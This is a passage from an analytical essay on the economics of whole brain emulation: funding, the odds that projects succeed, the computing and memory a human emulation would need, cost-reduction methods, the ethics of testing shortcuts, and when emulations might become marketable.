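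These prices don't show the cost of a 1% chance of success, because a backer can pay in stages and stop if one fails. Suppose a project spends $100 million on a fly with a 50% chance of success, then $1 billion on a mouse with a 20% chance, then $50 billion on a human with a 10% chance. The costs are close to Schons's, and the probabilities are invented for illustration. The overall chance of success is 1%. The project has a 50% chance of reaching the mouse stage and a 10% chance of reaching the human stage, so its expected cost is $0.1 billion + $0.5 billion + $5 billion, or $5.6 billion. An investor would need a prize of $560 billion to break even on average. If the investor had to commit the whole $51.1 billion at the start, the prize would have to be about $5.1 trillion.

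Paying in stages also makes it easier to reject bad proposals, since a team that can't emulate a fly won't get money to emulate a mouse. On these invented numbers, entry still costs more than five times Hanson's billion-dollar threshold. If the human stage cost ten times as much, the expected cost would be about $50 billion.

### Who is working on it in 2026

The dozens of well-funded competitors that Hanson describes do not exist yet. Zanichelli and colleagues say that everyone who works specifically on brain emulation could fit in a single workshop room. They estimate that basic neuroscience has received roughly half a billion dollars a year worldwide over the past two decades, split among many small academic grants. Only part of that work contributes to emulation.

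Eon Systems has the boldest deadline. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that in March 2026 the company announced plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, with a human brain as its long-term goal. Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading* compared this target with a recent map of part of a mouse's visual system, which took nine years. Eon's seed round raised about a third of 1% of what Schons thinks a mouse emulation would cost. The company will almost certainly miss its deadline unless it has since found several hundred times as much money or a much cheaper method.

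Most of the other groups are mapping brains or building tools, and don't claim to be making an emulation:

- The US National Institutes of Health started a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.
- Wellcome made a grant in 2024, which it describes in *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, to a British team that wants to map complete vertebrate brains, including mammalian ones.
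- Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google have spent more than $10 million since 2019 on a single zebrafish larva, according to Schons. They recorded about 70,000 of its neurons during behaviour and then scanned the same brain, after hundreds of attempts.
- Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the fly connectome, has a $19 million project at the University of Vermont. As The Transmitter reported in *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), he has decided against mapping another large brain and will make smaller maps for biologists who lack the equipment.

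Larger donors can easily end up funding something other than an emulation. On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, funded by the investor Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Stanford would not disclose the sum. The result would be a simulation rather than an emulation of anyone, because the scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, not individual neurons.

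Private investors fund brain technology that can treat patients. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion, including commitments, for 31 companies that make brain implants or related devices. Neuralink alone accounts for $1.24 billion. An implant company can sell to people with paralysis or blindness before it reaches its more distant goals. An emulation company has no comparable early customers, although drug firms might pay for a good mouse emulation.

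Investors also lack basic information about the market. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a study of the economics of emulation and its possible market size as one of the projects that could be done for about $100,000. For their largest budget, above $10 billion, they imagine a single coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies on the scale of the Human Genome Project or the CERN physics laboratory, a decade or more from now. If they are right, the last stage might be one large public programme with no commercial rivals.

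That would be consistent with Hanson's account, in which the race begins only when investors think a human emulation is feasible soon. Nobody can reasonably think that yet. But his account requires a long earlier period in which someone other than these investors pays for the basic work, and that funder may also decide who gets to use the results.

### The chance that anyone succeeds

Suppose the race begins and each project has a 1% chance of success. If their results are independent, the probability that at least one of N projects succeeds is 1 − 0.99^N. Fifty projects would probably all fail, and it would take 69 to reach even odds of at least one success. Hanson wrote that "eventually, however, a project would succeed", but that is likely only if there are several waves of a few dozen projects, or if the odds improve as the science advances.

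The projects' results would not be independent, because all of them would rely on the same neuroscience. Suppose there is a 90% chance of an obstacle that nobody can overcome, and that without it each project independently has a 10% chance of success. Each project then has a 1% chance overall (0.1 × 0.1), but the chance that at least one of N projects succeeds is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^N), which never exceeds 10%.

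| Number of projects | Independent chances of 1% | Shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

If the same obstacle could stop every project, going from fifty projects to a hundred adds almost nothing to the chance that one succeeds. The money would be better spent on finding out whether the obstacle exists.

Some problems could make many projects fail together. Chemically fixed tissue might not retain everything an emulation needs, or nobody might work out the update rules in time. Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave one method of preserving brains a median chance of about 40% of keeping enough structure. On that estimate, there is about a 60% chance that every project relying on the method would fail, even if none of them made a mistake. Other risks, such as running out of money or spoiling a tissue sample,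 may affect only one team.

Shared obstacles also change what investors should conclude from failure. If projects succeed or fail independently, the twenty-first has the same 1% chance as the first. In the example with a shared obstacle, twenty failures raise the probability that the obstacle exists from 90% to nearly 99%, and the next project's chance falls to about 0.13%. Investors would then be right to stop funding projects, even though the obstacle might not exist.

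If there is no obstacle, on the other hand, about five of fifty projects would succeed. If each project instead had an independent 1% chance, an average of only about 1.3 would succeed in the cases where any did. The more the projects' success depends on the same unknown facts, the more likely it is that if one succeeds, others will too.

### How earlier projects ended

Hanson's claim that most projects would fail follows from a 1% chance of success. His separate claim that they would fail within a decade depends on how patient investors are. There are too few brain emulation projects to give a meaningful completion rate, but three well-known efforts to simulate nervous systems provide a rough check.

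Blue Brain began in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Its goal was to build detailed digital models of rodent brain tissue, and the Swiss government provided most of the funding. In 2015 the team published a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. They had measured samples of cells and used statistical rules to fill in the rest, so the model did not copy any individual rat's cortex. The project closed at the end of 2024, and a non-profit successor now offers its software, cell data and models to other researchers.

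Markram, who said in a 2009 talk that building a human brain was possible within ten years, also led the early Human Brain Project. The European Union backed the project from 2013 to 2023 and provided roughly two-thirds of its budget of about €600 million. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. Its leadership then changed, and it shifted more of its effort to brain atlases, computing and shared data. It ended without a working model of a human brain.

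Some of the Human Brain Project's hardware found a commercial use. SpiNNcloud, a German start-up founded in 2021, builds computers from a brain-inspired chip that a team in Dresden developed within the project. EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action* reports that in June 2025 the European Innovation Council selected the company for €10 million in funding. SpiNNcloud sells energy-efficient computing for AI, so a failed emulation project can produce a useful business in a different industry.

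OpenWorm has run since 2011 on very little money, including about $120,000 raised from the public in 2014. Its code is open, and Zanichelli and colleagues suggest spending about $1 million to adapt its software to other animals, so that modellers of different species could use a common standard.

None of the three projects achieved an emulation, and none closed before its tenth year. Hanson might fairly reply that governments and volunteers can put up with losses that investors would not, so these cases are weak evidence about commercial projects. But they do suggest a common outcome that his account leaves out, in which a project that hasn't succeeded moves to an easier goal instead of closing.

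The mapping projects that succeeded were also slow. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that the worm and fly connectomes each took more than ten years. An investor who insisted on results within a decade might have closed both projects shortly before they finished. Ten years is therefore a short time for this kind of work, though two remembered successes are no guide to how many similar projects failed.

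Drug development suggests that private investors can sometimes be more patient. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and development often takes more than ten years, yet companies keep funding it. They can spread their money over many drugs and stop at the end of any trial, and patents protect the drugs that succeed. Emulation investors could also fund projects in stages, but they would find it harder to spread their money effectively if the projects all shared an obstacle, and harder to rely on patents if Shulman was right.

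### What rivals learn from a failure

In Hanson's account, failed projects leave behind "corpses warning others about what not to try". These warnings greatly improve the odds that some project succeeds. Suppose only one of ten ways to build an emulation works, and ten projects each try one way in turn. If every failure is public, later projects avoid repeating it, so one of the ten must succeed. If failures stay secret and each project chooses at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 65%.

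The field has been fairly open so far. Anyone can download the fly connectome, and Shiu and colleagues published their model of the fly's brain with its assumptions clearly stated. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, argues that the model is valuable mainly because it is simple enough to refute. Researchers tested its predictions by using light to activate particular neurons in living flies. Some predictions were right, and other modellers can use the wrong ones to decide where to look.

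Companies have more reason to be selective about what they publish. Eon published a technical account within days of announcing its virtual fly, and the code for the brain model was already public. But according to The Decoder, Eon had not released the new part that connects the brain to a body. Outsiders needed that part most to judge the demonstration. A company trying to raise money also has little reason to publish its failures, and one that has closed may have nobody left to write them up. Former employees would carry some of the lessons to their next jobs, though they might not know why the project as a whole failed.

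Even a completely public failure can be hard to interpret. An emulation may fail because of a poor scan, wrong equations, missing molecules or too little data, and its behaviour may not reveal which. Researchers still disagree about what to learn from the roundworm. Critics often cite it as evidence against emulation in general, but Schons blames the difficulty of recording from it. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current software can follow, so the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons.

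If Schons is right, the failure to emulate the worm has little bearing on a fish larva, which researchers can hold still under a microscope. If the main problem is the chemical signalling that a wiring diagram omits, it could also affect emulations of every larger brain. As of 2026, OpenWorm's publications don't give an investor enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

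## Making a working emulation cheaper

Almost nobody will be able to afford to employ the first working emulation. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of running a human emulation in real time at about $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional. In Hanson's account, the leading project then shifts from improving fidelity to cutting costs.

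### Computing needs

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing a human emulation would take at each level of detail. They counted the parts a model would track and the operations (single additions or multiplications) needed to update them. They also projected when $1 million would buy enough processing power, using a fast trend from supercomputers and a slower one from ordinary computers.

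| What the model follows | Operations per second | Memory (petabytes) | Year, fast trend | Year, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 2044 | 2087 |
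| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 2111 | 2201 |

Computing power became cheaper far more slowly than the fast trend predicted. In 2024, the supercomputer El Capitan could do about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Machines of its class typically cost $600 million, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The computing power that $1 million was supposed to buy in 2019 therefore cost more than 300 times as much five years later.

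Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needed for two brain models. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, while the other gives each neuron five compartments with realistic ion channels, and synapses that weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after use. Simulating a human brain with the second model takes about 10¹⁹ operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). That is several hundred times less processing than the roadmap's estimate for a similar model, mostly because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Their figures also leave out long-term learning, neuromodulators, glial cells and the computing needed to fit the model to data.

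The forum post starts from the five-compartment model, adds long-term learning, applies several savings and estimates that one emulation would need 20,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so running the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour. The post also projects that the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations if nobody used the chips for anything else. The roadmap's estimates imply that a virtual body and a convincing environment would add only a handful of chips.

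The number of synapses is a large uncertainty in this estimate. The post assumes 170 trillion, but Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates for the whole brain from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 1,000 trillion, the same method would give about 120,000 chips and a cost of about $240,000 an hour.

Existing human-scale simulations run much slower than real time. The Fudan group's model of 86 billion simple neurons, with 47.8 trillion synapses, ran on about 14,000 graphics chips and took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate one second, depending on how often the neurons fired. A Japanese model of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, took 578 seconds per simulated second on nearly 83,000 supercomputer nodes.

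### Why memory sets the price

In the five-compartment model, each synapse needs about 16 bytes to record its strength, its recent use and the neuron it connects to. For 170 trillion synapses, that is 2.7 petabytes, and the variables for long-term learning roughly double it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding the data would take tens of thousands of them.

A simple program also has to read and update every synapse 10,000 times per simulated second, because it advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. A better program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. The table shows how many H100-equivalents each part of the job needs to run in real time, using the forum post's inputs and including long-term learning.

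| Part of the job | Every synapse at every step | Only when a spike arrives, with 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | about 450,000 | about 10,000 |
| Holding the data | about 60,000 | about 44,000 |
| Moving data between memory and processor | about 1 million | about 12,000 to 36,000 |

The better program does far less arithmetic, but it still has to store inactive synapses. A synapse that has been inactive all day may hold part of a memory, and the program may need it within a fraction of a millisecond.

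In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing power to be a more serious obstacle than memory. Processors have since improved much faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing power of a leading supercomputer of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

Two of the forum post's numbers need correcting. Its author says an AI model wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations, and that they are less polished than the rest. The appendix gives 5,000 chips for the arithmetic in the table's right-hand column because it counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, once as fewer operations and again as faster chips. Counting it once gives the 10,000 shown in the table.

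The other problem, too little memory, affects the price. The post says that an emulation has to keep three to five petabytes in memory, which would take about 38,000 to 63,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Its 20,000 chips hold only 1.6 petabytes. The mismatch arises because the central estimate in the appendix assumes that engineers have already deleted many of the weaker synapses, reducing the total to about two petabytes. Even two petabytes would need 25,000 chips. Without any deletion, the post's own figure of 3.5 petabytes requires about 44,000 chips, or $88,000 an hour. If the learning variables keep their full precision, the total rises to about 4.5 petabytes and the price to $112,000 an hour.

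So the $40,000 estimate already includes a saving that nobody has tested on a brain model. The builders of a first emulation would be reluctant to delete anything, which makes about $100,000 an hour a better guess on the same assumptions.

The processors would be idle part of the time. If the chips are there mainly for their memory, the owner can run the emulation faster on the same hardware and get more subjective hours for the same rent. The post puts the limit at a speed of about 5, which would lower the cost to $8,000 per subjective hour. At that speed, updating the neurons takes just over half of the time available for each step, leaving the rest for synapses and communication between chips. At a speed of 10, updating the neurons alone would take longer than the whole step. With the arithmetic corrected, 20,000 chips could manage a speed of only about 2, at $20,000 per subjective hour,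 and moving the data might make it slower still.

### Where savings could come from

Computing only when neurons fire saves the most computation. Neurons in the cortex fire between one and five times a second on average, so no spike has occurred in more than 99.9% of a simple program's updates. Between spikes, the variables of a synapse decay along a known curve, so the program can wait for the next spike and then calculate their values in about 100 operations, instead of using 80,000 operations a second to track them. This cuts the computation for synapses by a factor of several hundred. The post's estimate for the whole emulation is only a factor of 10 to 50, because the neurons still need constant updating and passing spikes between chips takes time.

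This method carries little risk to fidelity, since it solves the same equations. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that detailed neuron models change continuously and are hard to simulate this way, and that the advantage shrinks in dense networks with many spikes. Most brain-modelling software doesn't support the method yet.

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the speed of the arithmetic and cuts the basic record of a synapse from 16 bytes to about 10. The record shrinks by less than half because the address of the target neuron still takes 32 bits. But a 16-bit number has only about three significant digits, so adding 0.0001 to a synapse's strength of 1 gets rounded back to exactly 1. If learning consists of thousands of such small steps, the emulation would never learn. Rounding errors could also change whether a neuron near its firing threshold fires. Engineers can keep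 the sensitive values in 32 bits, but this saves less memory.

Pruning means deleting the weakest synapses to save memory. The forum post suggests that removing 50 to 90% of synapses could cut memory by a factor of 2 to 10. Synaptic strengths vary enormously, and the weakest synapses contribute little individually, but they may contribute a lot together. Some synapses that are weak on the day of the scan may also be the ones that would have strengthened when the person next learned something, so a pruned emulation might pass every test in its first week but learn poorly.

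Simpler neuron models would barely reduce the number of chips, though they would help an owner who wanted to run the emulation faster. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, compared with about 3,500 for the five-compartment neuron, but neurons account for only 2% of the arithmetic in the simple program and very little of the memory. A cruder model of the cerebellum would have the same effect. The cerebellum contains 69 of the brain's 86 billion neurons and might seem dispensable for desk work, but on the synapse counts used here, nearly all the synapses are in the cortex.

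Simpler synapses would save more. The Fudan group's chips had less than five bytes of memory for each synapse in the model. At that rate, a brain with 170 trillion synapses would fit on about 10,000 H100s, at $20,000 an hour. But five bytes can't hold the variables that let a synapse learn, and an emulation that can't learn would be of little use as a worker.

The largest possible saving, and the least certain, would come from distillation, which means training artificial neural networks to replace parts of the emulation. For example, a network could learn to produce the same output spikes as a region of visual cortex, and then take its place. To suggest how much this might save, the post cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do the brain's cognitive work. Around ten H100s can do that, and renting them costs about $20 an hour. However,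 Carlsmith's estimate is for matching what brains can do, which doesn't require preserving anyone's memories, and it ignores the hardware's memory limit.

Distillation is easiest over short periods. The post's author thinks engineers could probably train a network to reproduce a person's next few seconds at a reasonable price, but is much less confident that a network could reproduce how the person's beliefs and memories change over months. Learning those changes might require examples that last for months, and at $40,000 an hour, one subjective year of the original emulation costs about $350 million. A network that has learned only to match the outputs of part of a brain is also, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, a simulation of that part rather than an emulation. If engineers replaced enough parts with such networks, the product would no longer be an emulation, although an employer might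 not care.

Finally, the hardware could improve. General-purpose AI chips suit emulation badly because much of their advertised power, as in Nvidia's H100, comes from circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, which don't help with a brain's sparse, irregular connections. A machine built for emulation would have fewer processors and more memory. Intel's Hala Point, a research system whose chips compute only when spikes arrive, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines could hold a human brain's neurons, but holding its synapses would take more than 1,300. Running the same equations on a better chip poses no risk to fidelity, but designing the chip takes years and makes the model harder to change afterwards.

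### From $40,000 an hour to $200

The cost has to fall by a factor of 200 from the forum post's central figure to match the professional's $200, which takes about 7.6 halvings. If better software cuts the cost tenfold, hardware prices have to halve about 4.3 times to cover the remaining factor of 20.

Estimates of how long this will take depend on which hardware trend one uses. Because memory is the limit, memory trends are more relevant than processing trends.

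| Trend | Time per halving | 7.6 halvings | 4.3 halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per dollar, as Sandberg and Bostrom measured it in 2008 | 1.4 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| Memory of leading supercomputers, 2004 to 2024 | 2.2 years | 17 years | 10 years |
| Speed of reading memory, past two decades | 2.9 years | 23 years | 13 years |

Only the first row is a price trend, and it is old. The other two rows are based on performance figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and assume that a machine of a given rank costs the same in each generation. If machines get more expensive, the wait will be longer. The middle row seems the most reasonable guide. On that trend, hardware improvements alone would take about 17 years, and a tenfold software gain would shorten that to about ten. Starting from $88,000 instead would add two or three years.

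Those are long periods for a company that is paying its staff and has nothing to sell. They also give rivals plenty of time to catch up. A fast race to market therefore needs large software savings beyond those the $40,000 already includes.

AI offers an encouraging precedent. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks had fallen five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributed about a threefold drop a year to better algorithms. At that threefold rate, the cost of an emulation would fall from $40,000 to $200 in less than five years, even if hardware got no cheaper.

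An emulation's cost would probably fall more slowly than that. An AI company can discard its old model and train a smaller one from scratch. If the new model gets the same score, the price of that capability has fallen, even if the two models have nothing in common inside. An emulation's owners have to keep a particular person's memories, skills and temperament, so they can only modify what they have. Testing each change would also take longer, because a fault in learning or mood may take a year to appear, while an AI benchmark takes hours. On the other hand, the first emulations may be so inefficient that they leave more room for improvement. AI prices also fell quickly partly because so many engineers were working on them, and a working emulation would attract engineers too.

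### The dispute over easy gains

Hanson expected engineers to bring the cost down by several factors of ten through trial and error.

Yudkowsky didn't think trial and error would get them that far. He argued that to make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane, engineers would have to understand what its parts were doing. They could then use that understanding to improve the mind, or to write an AI without copying anyone. If so, the cheap but otherwise ordinary human worker at the centre of Hanson's scenario would be overtaken by something more capable before it reached the market.

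Hanson replied that the first emulation would include unnecessary detail, so many of the early savings would come from removing it.

The savings described above support Hanson up to a point. Updating synapses only when a spike arrives and using shorter numbers reduce the requirement from about a million chips to about 44,000, and neither method requires knowing how a brain thinks. Engineers could also test many simplifications mechanically. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested building a model at the highest possible resolution and using it as a standard to measure how far a simpler model can deviate before anyone notices a difference. Engineers could do this for one brain region at a time without knowing what the region is for.

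But the easy gains may run out before the emulation is anywhere near affordable. A first emulation that ran slowly on a huge machine might cost millions of dollars per subjective hour. A hundredfold reduction would bring that down to tens of thousands, roughly where the forum post's estimate begins. Hanson could therefore be right that several factors of ten are easy but wrong about how soon anyone could sell the result. The first emulation can also only be so wasteful, because the project must be able to run it. A model that followed every protein would need 10²⁶ operations a second to run in real time, far too many for all the world's AI chips even if it ran a thousand times slower.

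Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to the last factor of 200. Deleting most of a brain's synapses, or replacing a region with something smaller, is much safer when the people doing it know what the synapses and regions do.

Distillation complicates Yudkowsky's argument. Training a network to imitate a brain region requires many examples but no theory of how the region works, and in 2008 few people expected such methods to become as powerful as they have. So engineers might achieve large savings without the deep understanding he thought necessary. This only partly supports Hanson's scenario, because a team good enough at training networks to replace pieces of a human brain could probably also train a useful AI not based on a brain.

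### Testing shortcuts on a person

Trial and error is expensive as well as slow. At $40,000 an hour, running an emulation for one subjective week to see whether it stays sane costs $6.7 million, so testing a hundred shortcuts this way would cost $670 million. Early savings would make later tests cheaper, which is a reason to start with the methods that are least likely to cause harm and need the least testing.

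A more serious objection is that the emulation may be conscious, and a bad shortcut could then leave a person confused, terrified or in pain. Developers who work by trial and error plan to take this risk repeatedly, knowing that many of the shortcuts will fail. As the post points out, distillation raises the same concern, because producing the training examples could mean putting someone through years of experience.

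Hanson answered that projects could find volunteers. They probably could, since a project needs only a few people and could search the whole world for them. Every copy would also remember agreeing. The consent would be unusually well informed in one respect, because the volunteer could talk to copies that had already been through some of the tests.

Consent given before the scan isn't enough, because the copy might change its mind once it was running, as people in medical trials are allowed to do. A shortcut that damaged its judgement or speech could leave it unable to say so. The engineers could stop the run and restore a state saved before the test. The restored copy wouldn't remember the test, but any suffering during it would still have happened.

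A careful project could avoid some of this by testing simplified regions on recorded signals, without running a whole mind, and by trying each shortcut on animal emulations first. It would still have to run the altered person for several months, and it can't promise the volunteer beforehand that those months will be bearable.

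## When an emulation can be sold

An emulation is marketable when an hour of its work costs its owner less than the same work would cost from a person. Let C be the running cost per clock hour, s the speed, w the person's hourly wage, and q the emulation's productivity relative to that person over one subjective hour. The condition is then

C / s < w × q

The table uses the $40,000 running cost from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* and assumes that an emulation is as productive as a professional who earns $200 an hour. All three rows assume the same hardware.

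| Speed | Cost per subjective hour | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $400,000 | 2,000-fold |
| 1 (real time) | $40,000 | 200-fold |
| 5 | $8,000 | 40-fold |

With the arithmetic corrected, that hardware could probably reach a speed of only about 2, which leaves a 100-fold shortfall. The shortfall is larger if engineers keep all the synapses.

The formula includes only working hours. If an emulation works eight hours in every twenty-four and its owner keeps it running while it sleeps and relaxes, each working hour costs three times as much. In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a way to reduce this cost. Each morning, an emulated plumber splits into a thousand copies, and each copy spends two hours on a different job. All but one then end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. The owner gets 2,000 hours of work and pays for only 22 hours of rest. But the survivor remembers just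 one of the thousand jobs, so the method suits short tasks that don't depend on one another. Hanson himself pointed out, in a comment on the economist Bryan Caplan's 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, that in many jobs workers improve by learning about their customers, tools and suppliers.

### Paying extra for speed

Some customers would pay more than the usual wage for fast work. Suppose a software fault is costing a company $1 million an hour, and an engineer would need ten hours to find it. An equally good emulation running at five times human speed would find it in two hours, saving the company $8 million. At $40,000 a clock hour, the emulation would cost $80,000. Hiring five engineers instead might not help if each step of the search depends on the one before. So a project might make some sales while its emulation was still far too expensive for ordinary work. But such emergencies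 are rare, and the emulation would already have to know the company's software.

To show the advantage of much higher speeds, Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives the example of an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, which gets nearly three years to think about a problem while a person gets a day. Hanson thought fast minds would be worth most in software races, in controlling small machines that react quickly, and in management. He described a firm of 341 people in which every manager has four subordinates. One emulation running at 21 times human speed could replace the top 21 managers and would spend less time in meetings. At 5 times human speed, an emulation could replace the chief executive and the four managers directly below.

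Most jobs would offer a smaller premium for speed, because a fast worker has to wait for slower colleagues and customers. Hanson expected emulations that deal with ordinary people to run at about human speed.

### Spreading the cost of the scan

The running cost doesn't include the scan. If scanning one person costs F and N copies each work H hours, the scan adds F / (N × H) to the cost of an hour's work. F is about $4 billion with improved expansion microscopes, according to the forum post. The table is based on each copy working 10,000 hours, or about five years full time.

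| Copies of one person | Scan cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | $400,000 |
| 10 | $40,000 |
| 2,000 | $200 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.40 |

All the world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulations at the end of 2026. Until emulations need far fewer chips, nobody can run enough copies to make the scan a minor expense. At today's rent of $2 an hour per chip, an emulation that costs $200 an hour to run would need about 100 chips. A million copies would then need 100 million chips, roughly the stock the post projects for the end of 2027.

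The scan may cost more than $4 billion. Buying 16,000 microscopes would cost about that much, and storing the compressed images for a year at cloud prices would add another $2.4 billion. Even at $100 billion, roughly the forum post's estimate for scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes, the scan would add only $10 an hour when spread over a million copies.

A second scan would be cheaper, perhaps $1 billion, because the microscopes last for several years. But if the project ran only one copy of the person it scanned, that copy would still cost $100,000 an hour, not counting computing. A project does much better to choose one person carefully and run many copies.

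The cost of training can also be spread across copies. A course that takes 2,000 subjective hours costs $400,000 at $200 an hour, but only $4 per worker if the owner copies the graduate 100,000 times. Hanson told Gizmodo that once computers for emulations are plentiful, the wage in each type of job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to attract a second competitor.

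The wage w in that formula is not fixed, which is a problem for the first seller. A million copies competing for the same kind of work would drive down the wage that made them profitable. The seller could limit the drop by training copies of the same person for many different professions.

### Whom a project would scan

Hanson expected profit-seeking firms to scan the smartest and most conscientious people they could find who would also adapt well to life as emulations. He thought most emulations would descend from a few hundred people. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he told his interviewer, Horgan, that he was already too old to found one of these successful "clans".

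Hanson had argued since at least 2000 that companies, not private individuals, would make most of the first choices. In *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over* (Hanson, 2000), he reasoned that emulations would become profitable well before most people could afford a scan that left them alive, and he offered this premise for others to attack.

Caplan thought that Hanson had not taken his own argument far enough. He asked why firms that could pick anyone wouldn't copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who would serve without complaint. Such emulations would behave much less like ordinary people than the ones Hanson describes. Hanson replied to another commenter that control isn't always easy, and compared an emulation's owners to the shareholders of a public company. Caplan's point seems strong for routine work but weaker for research or management, where an employer wants someone who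 will object to a bad plan.

Choosing the first person to scan would be harder than either of them suggests, because present scanning methods kill the volunteer. A skilled and healthy 35-year-old would be an excellent worker to copy but has the most to lose. Someone who is dying has less to lose, but may be older than Hanson thought suitable or have an illness that has damaged the brain. A large payment might help, and giving the volunteer's family $100 million would add only 2.5% to the cost of a $4 billion scan. But it would also raise doubts about whether the volunteer had agreed freely.

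Nobody would know beforehand whose brain scan would produce a stable emulation. If half of suitable volunteers' scans did, and the results were independent, scanning three people would give an 88% chance of at least one success. But the results might not be independent, because faulty update rules could ruin all three emulations.

The first professions to be emulated would probably be highly paid ones, since high wages raise the threshold. At $1,000 an hour, the 200-fold shortfall at real time falls to 40-fold. The work should also be possible through a screen. Hanson guessed that about 80% of emulations would work at virtual desks and the rest would control physical bodies. Surgeons earn a great deal, but an emulated surgeon would need excellent robotic hands and a hospital willing to use them. Chief executives earn more, but much of their job depends on relationships that an emulation of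 someone else wouldn't have.

Software development fits better. Many employers need similar skills, and they can test the code before they pay. The project could also put emulated engineers to work on the emulation itself before it had outside customers. Other kinds of AI might already do such work more cheaply.

### The wait before the first sale

Until a project crosses the threshold, it has a famous emulation that it can't sell profitably for ordinary work. Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008) describes this period. Miller reasoned that more hardware can make up for worse software, so the first emulation might run on machines worth billions of dollars. He suggested that the emulation might take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking.

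At that speed, the thousand hours of computing that Miller's imagined group rents for $300 million would give the emulation only a hundred subjective hours, or about four days. That is enough time for long conversations and some memory tests, but too little to find out whether the emulation could hold down a job. Miller's budget looks reasonable at 2026 prices. At $2 an hour each, $300 million rents 150,000 H100s for a thousand hours, more than three times the number needed to hold every synapse in a human brain.

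In *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) quoted a correspondent's objection that thousands of copies of an early emulation would not suddenly appear, because each would need a large and expensive computer. The objection holds for the years just after the first working emulation. If the memory of leading machines keeps doubling every 2.2 years at a constant price, hardware alone would take about 24 years to close a 2,000-fold gap. A tenfold saving from software would cut that to about 17 years.

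Miller mainly argues that the world would change between the first working emulation and the first sale. Once an emulation existed, however expensive, people who expected computing to keep getting cheaper would conclude that emulations would dominate the economy within their lifetimes. Students might avoid professions that looked easy to copy. Savers would have a reason to buy land and shares, since Hanson predicts that human wages will collapse while owners of such assets grow rich. Investors would put money into chips and microscopes, and rivals of the first project would find it much easier to raise money. Demand for chips could also make them more expensive to rent, which would delay the first sale until manufacturers caught up.

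Opponents would have the same warning. In another message from the 2000 exchange, Hanson quoted Hal Finney, who thought people would find emulations far more threatening than immigrants and would vote to restrict them rather than let themselves be replaced. If the first emulation is expensive and slow, voters might have a decade or more to pass restrictions before any employer could replace them.

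### Approval and adoption

Hanson allowed for a gap of months or years after the cost fell, while regulators approved emulations, sellers learned how to sell them, and customers reorganised. Each of these steps could cause a long delay.

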